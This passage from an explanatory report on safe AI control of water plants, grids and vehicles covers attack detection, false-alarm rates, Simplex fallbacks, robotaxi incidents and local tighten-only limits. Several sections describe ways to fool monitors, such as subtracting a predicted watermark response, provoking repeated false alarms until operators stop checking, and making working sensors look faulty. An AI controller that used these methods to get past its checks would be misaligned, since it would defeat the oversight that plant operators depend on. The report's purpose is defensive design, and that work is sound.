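Watermarking fails against an attacker who can predict how the plant will respond. Mattos and colleagues simulated such an attack on the fluoride dosing at a Malaysian drinking water plant. The attacker changes the dosing command, then subtracts the expected effect of that change from the real sensor reading. The altered reading would still contain the plant's response to the watermark's small secret adjustment, so the watermark check would pass.

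Apart from noise, only the attacker's prediction error shows in the reading. If an attacker raised the chlorine at the works by 1 milligram per litre using a model that was 5% off, the reading would move by 0.05 milligrams per litre. Making the change slowly hides it further.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an AI controller can detect when it has learned by trial and error. Such a controller estimates the long-term reward of each action. Their detector raises an alarm if the results keep differing from these estimates. They proved that, given enough data, it can guarantee catching the attack without false alarms only if

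Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

Here ε is an upper bound on the error in the controller's own estimates, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to future rewards. Φ is the smallest shift in expected reward that the mistakes in the attacker's model would cause. If γ is 0.9, Φ must be more than 3.8 times ε, so the controller has to know the plant considerably better than the attacker does. An owner who can't be sure of that needs a measurement the attacker can't reach, such as the hand test.

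### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a check at the works runs every minute and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 times. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the check causes about 5.3 false alarms a year. Suppose also that the AI really loses its integrity once in ten years and the check catches 95% of such cases, which makes 0.095 real alarms a year. The probability that an alarm is real is then

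0.095 / (0.095 + 5.256) ≈ 1.8%.

At 1.8%, limiting the AI is a better choice than halting, based on the works' cost figures. If the works halted for eight hours at every alarm, false stops would cost about $530,000 a year to prevent harm that averages $95,000 a year.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when intrusions into a computer network are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. In his example, a network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. He expected staff would soon learn to ignore such a detector.

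Real checks often have much higher false-alarm rates than the one at the works. Blakely calculated that a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day when there is a decision every 30 seconds. *SRLR* (2025), a method for detecting attacks on industrial controllers, had a rate of 0.68%. It would give almost ten false alarms a day if run once a minute.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-alarm rates had improved by at most a factor of ten in nearly two decades. Papers define "false alarm rate" in conflicting ways, and some use it to mean the share of attacks a detector misses. A buyer would do better to ask how many false alarms a year to expect at their own plant.

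### Requiring two checks to agree

The works can cut false stops by halting only when two checks agree. If the checks are independent, both give a false alarm in the same minute only once in 10 billion minutes, and both catch a real compromise about 90% of the time (0.95²). An alarm from both is real more than 99.9% of the time, but the works misses almost twice as many compromises as with one check.

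These figures depend heavily on independence, as the last two rows show:

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Compromises caught | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5.3 | 95% | 1.8% |
| Two independent checks | 0.00005 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Two checks that share 1% of their false alarms | 0.05 | 90% | 63% |
| Two checks that share 10% of their false alarms | 0.5 | 90% | 15% |

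Real checks usually share something, such as sensors, a power supply or one engineer's mistaken idea of how the plant works. A pump starting up can disturb the flow, pressure and chlorine readings at once.

A system that acts on any single alarm will often act on a false one. If ten independent sensors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Designers can compensate by making each sensor's threshold stricter. But *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), a study of water networks, warns that corrections which ignore the links between sensors can be too strict and miss real events. It recommends a statistic that accounts for those links.

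A sensible compromise is to put the AI into its limited mode after one alarm while a different kind of check runs, and to consider halting the works only if that check confirms the alarm.

### Delays and latching

Designers can also reduce false stops by waiting to see whether an alarm persists. One of the false alarms in *SRLR* occurred because a tank's level took time to return to normal after a valve closed.

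However, waiting uses up the time to harm. At the plant that Mattos and colleagues modeled, a change in dosing takes 27 minutes to show up in the treated water. If the works had the same delay, an overdose that becomes harmful in 1.7 hours would run for 27 minutes before the sensor detected it. Taking another 15 minutes to confirm the alarm would leave an hour to respond. *BALLAST* (2026) cites a review that found most detection models are designed for accuracy or speed and don't account for this window.

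Once a check triggers a response, the response should usually *latch*, meaning it stays in place until a person resets it. Without a latch, a loose wire could keep switching the works between the AI and the fallback controller. An attacker could also show normal readings just long enough to put a compromised AI back in charge.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents that follows a similar rule but has not yet been tested empirically. Each stage of the monitor can tighten the restrictions on an agent but never relax them, because an attacker could otherwise trick the monitor into loosening its thresholds. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which strict thresholds block more actions, the monitor counts the blocks as further anomalies, and the thresholds become stricter still.

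A latched false alarm at 3 a.m. lasts until someone arrives to reset it, so the latch should lock out the AI and leave the pumps running on the fallback controller.

### Alarms set off on purpose

The TRITON attackers tripped a safety controller and stopped the refinery for more than a week, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. FireEye, the security company that investigated, believed with moderate confidence that they shut it down by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. But Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* pointed out that an attacker with this access could trigger a shutdown deliberately, or loosen the controller's limits so that it no longer reacts to danger.

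An attacker could trigger the fallback at the works without breaking into a safety controller, by blocking the AI's heartbeat for five seconds. Signing the heartbeat prevents forgery but not blocking. The alarms that are easiest to provoke should therefore trigger the mildest responses. A lost heartbeat can switch dosing to the fallback controller, while stopping the pumps could require two alarms that arrive by separate routes.

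Another approach is to find the compromised sensor and disable only that one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tests this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep balanced. The system makes movements chosen to show which sensors are giving false readings, then continues without them. It did better than the alternatives tested, especially in long attacks. An attacker could try to exploit this by making working sensors look faulty, so that the system disables them until the compromised ones are in the majority. With three chlorine measurements, the works should disable at most one before an operator tests the water by hand.

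Repeated false alarms can also help an attacker go unnoticed. Axelsson noted that, as security experts had long known, the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the working day, when false alarms have made the staff careless. An attacker could set off the chlorine alarm every night for two weeks, then tamper with the dose once the operators had started resetting the alarm without looking. Operators should therefore have to record a cause before each reset and treat a run of unexplained alarms as a possible attack.

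## Falling back safely when a machine cannot simply stop

When an alarm locks out the AI at the waterworks, the fallback controller keeps the pumps and dosing running. This only helps if the fallback controller works and takes over before the tank is too empty or the water too far out of range to correct. Cars, aircraft and robots have the same problem, but their fallback often has less than a second to take over.

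### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this problem is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, summarized it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. It can be as complex as its makers like, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
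- A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there.
- A monitor watches the machine and switches to the fallback controller while the fallback can still succeed.

Falling back is easy when the task is sorting a list. A company can use a fast new sorting program that it doesn't fully trust, check that each result has the right items in the right order, and rerun the job on a slow, proven program if the check fails. The final lists are always correct, however bad the new program is. A physical machine is harder to protect because rerunning a steering command can't undo a crash, so the monitor has to switch to a proven controller before the damage happens.

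In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) set out to keep industrial systems reliable while engineers changed them. Simplex originally let engineers try out a new controller on a running system without endangering the system if the controller failed. The same design suits a neural network, which engineers can test but usually can't verify. Aerospace engineers use the broader name *runtime assurance*, which also covers methods that adjust a dangerous command instead of switching controllers. According to *GURU* (2026), they have used the Simplex pattern in flight control and spacecraft.

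The fallback controller doesn't need to do everything the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in capability as fundamental to Simplex. The fallback at the works wastes some chlorine and ignores electricity prices, which is acceptable.

The fallback needs to be different from the AI, because a second copy of the same neural network would probably make the same mistake at the same moment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy leaves a system vulnerable to such shared faults and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

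### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller can get from it to a safe state without causing harm on the way. The state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as a car's speed, its distance from an obstacle and the grip of the road. The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the machine leaves the set of recoverable states, allowing for the time the switch takes.

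Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller can only brake in a straight line. Switching to it takes 0.5 seconds, and the brakes then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t the switching time and a the braking, the car needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The switch must therefore happen before the clear distance ahead drops below 50 metres. If the monitor switches only when the obstacle is 40 metres away, the car still hits it at 10 metres per second, even though the fallback controller works perfectly.

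The boundary moves with the conditions:

| Speed | Time to switch | Braking | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 5 m/s² | 70 m |
| 20 m/s, slippery road | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 15 m |

A monitor also has to allow for the car's movement between checks. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres in each interval, so the monitor should switch at 52 metres, or slightly earlier if the AI might be speeding up.

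The same reasoning works for slow processes. Suppose the fallback for the works' pumps is a float switch that runs them at a fixed 500 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws 800 an hour during a three-hour morning rush. The tank then loses 300 cubic metres an hour, or 900 over the rush. If staff need an hour to get the float switch running, with the pumps off, the loss rises to 800 + 2 × 300 = 1,400. An AI that let the tank run down to 1,000 cubic metres before dawn, to wait for cheap electricity, would leave too little water for the fallback to supply the town through the rush. Nothing would look wrong, because the taps would still be running. The monitor should therefore enforce a minimum of 1,400 cubic metres at the start of the rush.

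A better fallback makes more states recoverable. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two fallbacks for a four-rotor drone flying a loop near a ceiling. A fallback that engineers derived from equations could recover from 60% of the states considered, while one that a computer learned could recover from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. A larger recoverable set also helped when nothing was going wrong, because methods with a smaller one forced the main controller to cut the loop short. But somebody has to verify a learned fallback, which gives up some of the simplicity that made Simplex attractive.

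### Tests on learned controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The motor has to keep turning the arm to hold the pole upright. A small neural network balanced the pole, with a simple conventional controller as the fallback.

The neural network and the fallback controller ran on one chip, which a program called a hypervisor divided into two isolated virtual computers. The virtual computer running the neural network had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. All its commands went through the other virtual computer, which ran the fallback controller and the monitor.

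The researchers described the pendulum's state, x, with two angles and two speeds of rotation. Nobody can calculate the exact set of recoverable states, so they fitted a smaller region inside it:

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that makes the region as large as possible. The left side works as an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is upright and still and reaches 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor checked it every 2 milliseconds. It switched to the fallback when the index reached 1, and returned control to the network only when the index had fallen below 0.1. The gap between these values stops the system from flipping rapidly between controllers. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands were arriving on time.

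When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it. The fallback controller recovered the pole, and the network then resumed. In 10,000 samples, a full round of control took at most 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the 4 available.

The monitor checked only the current state, not the predicted next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle move the pole out of the recoverable set between checks, though this never happened in their experiments. Returning control to the network automatically is appropriate after a push, because a push does not make the network less trustworthy. After suspected tampering, the switch to the fallback should latch so that control does not return automatically.

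In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) tested a learned controller on a harder task, flying a simulated drone through a forest. The drone's camera covered only 73 degrees in front of it, so a "shield" stored the positions of obstacles seen in the past 15 seconds, including those now beside or behind the drone. The shield adjusted any command that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle, and limited movement in directions the camera didn't cover. If the drone got too close anyway, the shield backed it up along the path it had just flown.

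Lee ran the same 180 missions with and without the shield:

| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

Crashes fell from 130 to 40, but 37 more missions ran out of time. That does no damage in simulation, but a real drone would eventually run out of battery. The results also come from flights at around 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and Lee offers no formal guarantee that the shield works.

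A fallback can itself cause harm. In a pilot test of an earlier version of the shield, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Most of these were collisions with obstacles beside or behind the camera. Designers should test the fallback controller while it is in control, starting from the difficult situations in which it will take over.

Even a proven fallback may behave a little differently on a real machine. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a runtime assurance system on an F-16 jet. The system supervised a human pilot, not an AI, and gradually took control away as the aircraft approached a limit on height, position or acceleration. It generally kept the jet within these limits even when the pilot deliberately flew unsafely, but there were minor violations. The proof covered a simplified model of the aircraft.

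### Cutting the power, pulling over and flying home

The simplest fallback is to stop, but there are several ways to do that. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts to rest.
- A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts it.
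- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but it isn't always the quickest or gentlest. A heavy spinning drum may coast for minutes after its power is cut, though its motor could have braked it in seconds. Suddenly cutting power to water pumps may cause a pressure surge that bursts a main, so it's better to slow them over a minute or so. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need a category 2 stop to keep its grip.

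A controlled stop needs a working controller. If an attacker has altered the AI, the AI shouldn't be in charge of slowing the pumps. A category 2 stop also leaves the motors powered, so a bad command can start them again.

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue a trip, it aims for a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, since a stopped car can still be in the way. At Level 3 of SAE's scale of automation, the car can first ask a human driver to take over. At Level 4, it has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), draft Chinese rules would also require this of Level 3 cars if the driver doesn't respond, and the car would have to stop somewhere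 that doesn't hinder traffic.

How a car should stop depends on what still works. A designer might start from a list like this:

| What has gone wrong | What still works | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The link to remote staff is down | Sensors, steering and brakes | Drive on to a legal parking place |
| The main driving computer has failed | A backup computer and some sensors | Slow down and pull onto the shoulder |
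| Most sensors have failed | Brakes | Brake in the lane with hazard lights on |
| The car has hit something it can't identify | Steering and brakes | Stay still until a person has looked |

Drones need a plan for losing the radio link to their pilot. Many small drones hover briefly in case the link returns, then climb to a preset height and fly back to where they took off. Others land where they are. A large uncrewed aircraft usually follows a route its operator planned in advance, so air traffic controllers can predict where it will go. In the United States, it can also broadcast transponder code 7400, which means it has lost its link.

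Flying home is a safe fallback only if the drone can still get there. A drone 3 kilometres away that flies at 10 metres per second needs 5 minutes to return in still air, but more than 8 against a headwind of 4 metres per second. If its battery will last only 7 minutes in that wind, it should land nearby instead. The plan also has to cover the loss of satellite navigation, because someone jamming the radio link may be jamming the satellite signals too.

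### The Cruise car that moved after it had stopped

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet (6 metres) while she was pinned between the wheels. She survived with severe injuries.

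Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before that vehicle hit her. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says the car then misclassified the collision, which led it to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to the car failing to detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of it had hit her, and being wrong about its own position.

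Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor bump because it clears the lane, but the car chose it based on its perception of the crash, which had failed. The car had been tracking a pedestrian, then registered a collision and could no longer locate her. A simpler rule to stay still in that situation could have avoided the failure without identifying the type of impact. More generally, a car that has already stopped after a collision should need strong evidence before it moves again, because blocking a lane for perhaps half an hour does much less harm than driving with someone underneath.

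In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their collision-response software so that they would stay still in situations like this one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

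### The Waymo cars that waited

Staying put was the wrong response during the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, when some of Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to answer their confirmation requests.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion.

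The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. At least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

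Asking for help failed as a fallback because every car relied on the same group of people. Their queue can grow quickly even when requests arrive only slightly faster than they can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 33 arrive. After 55 minutes, 165 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five and a half minutes to reach the front. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also stuck behind others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

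Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting the rule to the size of its fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline. It declined to disclose its ratio of cars to remote operators.

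These changes should help in the next power cut. But smoke, floods or an earthquake could overload the same queue with different questions, and an alert doesn't add staff to answer them. A more general solution would be to limit how long a car may wait for an answer. After that, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop, as Waymo already designs its cars to do, or move to the side of the road if it couldn't cross safely. The Cruise crash is a reason not to apply this rule to cars that have just hit something.

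### Mass stoppages in 2026

Three months later, on the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, although 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) mentions several rear-end collisions.

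The same Chinese report attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown the more likely cause. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

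If the cause was a lost link, the cars' own sensors and brakes may well have been working. In that case, they could have driven to the next exit and parked, much as a drone that loses its link flies to a set destination. Instead they used a fallback suited to a car whose sensors have failed, in fast traffic on a ring road.

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day and returned to some of the suburbs in August. China also stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). TechNode reported that China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems takes effect on July 1, 2027. The standard defines when a car must begin a minimal risk maneuver and how to carry it out (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard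 for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). 凤凰网 reported that the version submitted for approval in June required a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, which would cover both Waymo's queue and Wuhan's lost link.

San Francisco had further trouble on July 4, 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show. Several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. A car standing in traffic still uses power for its computers and sensors, so it can't wait there indefinitely. Its monitor should reserve enough charge to reach a parking place, as a drone's should reserve enough to get home.

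Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026, and it paused the service around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* lists two cars that got stuck, one blocking a flooded intersection. Withdrawing cars early meant fewer needed a fallback at the same time.

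## Containing faults at local devices without a central AI

Waymo's cars waited for remote staff, and the robotaxis in Wuhan probably stopped because they had lost contact with a cloud computer. In both cases, the cars depended on a remote system even though they could have protected themselves. Industrial companies can likewise use a central AI to run a power grid or forty waterworks, but engineers can also build the equipment at each site to limit the damage from a fault without the AI.

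The equipment in question consists of *edge components*, such as relays, valve controllers and small computers beside the machinery, which can act without a central system. The argument for letting them limit dangerous actions has four premises:

1. Some harm happens faster than a central controller can respond.
2. The links to the center sometimes fail, and may fail because of the same emergency.
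3. A central AI can fail at every site at once.
4. An attacker who takes over the center must not be able to switch off the limits on what it can order.

If these premises hold, each dangerous device needs a limit that it enforces with its own sensors, logic and power. The central system may tighten that limit but may never loosen it remotely.

At the waterworks, an overdose takes 1.7 hours to become harmful, so a central controller would usually have time to respond. The case for local limits there depends on the other three premises rather than on speed. Speed matters much more on a power grid.

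### A grid that loses a tenth of its supply

In Europe, the current on the grid alternates at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and conventional generators all spin in step with it. If supply suddenly falls short of demand, the spinning generators make up the difference from their stored energy. This slows them down, so the frequency drops. Its initial rate of change is

df/dt = −(ΔP × f₀) / (2H).

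Here ΔP is the shortfall as a fraction of the grid's output, and f₀ is the normal frequency. H is the *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the grid's full output. With a 10% shortfall and an H of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by

0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second.

Suppose that generators start disconnecting at 47.5 Hz to prevent damage, which makes the shortfall worse, and the frequency falls to that level in 4 seconds. To avoid this, grids use *load shedding*, in which relays disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their power. If the relays start at 49 Hz, which the frequency reaches after 1.6 seconds, they have 2.4 seconds to restore the balance. They should act within a second or two to leave a margin for error.

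The next table compares a local relay, which acts 0.2 seconds after the frequency passes 49 Hz, with two slower central controllers. The last column is for a grid with half the inertia, which might result from solar panels replacing spinning generators.

| What disconnects the customers | Frequency by then, H = 4 s | Frequency by then, H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Local relay | 48.9 Hz | 48.8 Hz |
| Central controller that takes 3 seconds | 48.1 Hz | 46.3 Hz |
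| Central controller that takes 5 seconds | 46.9 Hz | 43.8 Hz |

These figures are slightly pessimistic because they leave out generators that raise their output and motors that use less power as they slow down. A central computer with dedicated links could also respond in under a second. Central control could therefore be fast enough, but only if every link works during that second.

Load-shedding relays can coordinate without communication links, because the frequency is almost the same across the whole grid and each relay can measure it. Engineers might set one group to disconnect 5% of the load at 49 Hz, a second group another 5% at 48.8 Hz, and a third at 48.6 Hz. If generation falls 10% short of demand, the first two groups disconnect enough load to restore the balance, and the third doesn't act.

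A *protective relay* works even faster. It measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault, such as a fallen wire. This often takes about a tenth of a second.

### Lost links and shared failures

Communication equipment needs electricity, so a blackout can cut the links that people need to restore power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, voice systems failed at local distribution companies and power plants, which slowed the recovery. A flood could also cut a waterworks' data cable when its pumps most need attention.

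Suppose one central AI runs forty waterworks and is out of action 1% of the time. All forty works then lose their controller at once 1% of the time. If each works has its own controller, also out of action 1% of the time, the average number without a controller is still 0.4. But if the controllers fail independently, five or more are out at once only about 0.005% of the time. This matters because when all forty fail together, as with a mass halt, no neighbours are left to help.

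Independence is hard to achieve in practice. Forty controllers of the same model with the same password may all fail in one morning.

### Tightening without loosening

The rule that the center may only tighten a limit is simple to build. Suppose the controller on the works' dosing pump has an upper limit, L, of 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which a person can change only at the pump, with a key. The center sends its own limit, C, and the pump uses the lower of the two:

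limit in force = min(L, C).

If the AI sends a limit of 1.5 because the river is clean, the limit becomes 1.5. If an attacker sends 10, the limit stays at 2. The center can withdraw its own restriction, but this only returns the limit to L.

Tightening can also do harm. An attacker who set C to 0 would stop the chlorine completely, so the pump also needs a minimum of 0.5 that the center can't lower, and it should reject any upper limit below that. The worst an attacker could then do with these settings is hold the dose at the bottom of the acceptable range. The tighten-only rule is safe only if the tightest setting available to the center is also safe. If the center could set a relay to trip at a tiny current, an attacker could easily cause a blackout.

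The rule also has to cover software. Anyone who can remotely replace the program that enforces a limit can remove the limit, so updates need the same key.

This makes the limits slow to change. If river pollution required 3 milligrams per litre, someone would have to drive to the pump, and a company with forty works might need a day to change them all. Owners will be tempted to allow remote exceptions. A better compromise is for the center to propose a looser limit and for a person at the site to accept it by turning the key.

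### Safety systems separate from ordinary control

In refineries and chemical plants, the local limit is often a *safety instrumented system*. It has its own sensors, a simple logic unit and its own valve or switch, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, designers should keep them separate enough from ordinary control that one fault doesn't disable both.

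The standard grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. At safety integrity level 2, for example, a function may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times.

At the waterworks, a second flow meter and a meter on the chlorine line could feed a small circuit that closes a valve if the dose goes above 2.5 milligrams per litre. Unlike the guard, which checks the AI's orders, this circuit would respond to what the pump actually does. Closing the valve stops the chlorine, but if the tank is at its normal 1 milligram per litre, staff have about four hours to start the fallback controller before the chlorine level drops too low.

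Suppose a dangerous order gets past the guard once a year, and the safety system fails one time in 200, which assumes that staff test it regularly. An overdose then happens about once in 200 years. Now suppose that, to save money, the safety system shares the AI's flow meter, and that faults in this meter cause 5% of the dangerous orders. The safety system will miss all of those, so the rate becomes

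0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.055 a year,

or about once in 18 years. One shared meter has removed more than nine-tenths of the protection.

### Network zones and islands

Separate equipment helps less if an attacker can reach all of it through one network. Engineers therefore divide a plant's network into *zones* and limit what can pass between them. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US agency CISA and four government departments and bureaus, applies this to industrial equipment. "Zero trust" means assuming an attacker has already got in, so no user or device is trusted just for being inside the network.

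CISA and its partners recommend keeping safety systems in a separate zone from ordinary control. They also recommend that each zone be able to keep its critical functions running while relying as little as possible on outside networks. Where data only needs to travel one way, a plant can use a *data diode*, hardware that physically prevents traffic from flowing back.

A data diode would suit an AI that only gives advice, since it lets the AI read the plant's data but not send commands. The AI at the waterworks has to send commands, so it needs a path into the plant. That path should carry only a few settings, such as the pump speeds and the chlorine feed.

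*Islanding* means cutting a zone off and letting it run alone. A hospital does this when it disconnects from a failing grid and starts its generators. An island must contain everything it needs to run. An electrical island must match its own supply to its demand, and a waterworks that cuts its outside links needs a local copy of its control software and enough chlorine on site.

CISA warns that aggressively isolating industrial systems can itself cause safety incidents or stop production. Security staff should therefore work out with the plant's operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. The agencies also caution against relying on isolation alone, because people connect laptops and memory sticks to supposedly isolated networks, and incorrect settings can open a path between zones.

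### Official guidance on AI inside plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies, gives examples of AI in a plant at each level of the Purdue model, a common way of arranging industrial networks.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
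| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work and analysis of plant data |

Most of these uses give people information without controlling machinery, but the waterworks' AI sets the pumps and the dose directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit this kind of active control unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. That advice suits the waterworks, where operators have hours to respond, but no person can approve each action of a relay that must act within a tenth of a second. People have to decide how the relay will act beforehand, when they choose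 its settings.

The examples at level 1 show that a local device can contain AI. A small learned model beside the pump can be as hard to verify as a large one in a data center, so the fixed limit should be outside the model.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Language models have improved a lot since December 2025, but much of this advice doesn't depend on how capable they are. A safety system has to respond the same way every time, and quickly enough, and an engineer has to be able to prove that it will. A circuit that closes a valve at 2.5 milligrams per litre meets these requirements better than any language model could.

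In Section 4.2 of their guidance, on failsafe mechanisms, CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI systems to fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations. Adding AI to a plant creates new ways it can fail, so owners should update their existing safety procedures to cover these failures and explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Incident plans should cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary failures.

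The agencies leave the details to each industry, which is reasonable because safe states differ so much. But "fail gracefully" is a goal, and an owner could claim to meet it with a fallback that the AI can switch off. Adding the tighten-only rule would make the requirement much easier to check.

### Attackers at the safety controller

The best-known evidence against trusting local devices too much is the TRITON attack of 2017, in which the attackers reprogrammed a refinery's safety controllers.

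The refinery had a separate safety system, as IEC 61511 expects, but the attackers reached it through an engineering workstation connected to the plant's network. The controllers also had a hardware form of the tighten-only rule, a physical key switch meant to prevent remote changes, but staff had left it in the "program" position, which allowed them. Once the malware was in a controller's memory, it could make further changes regardless of the key's position.

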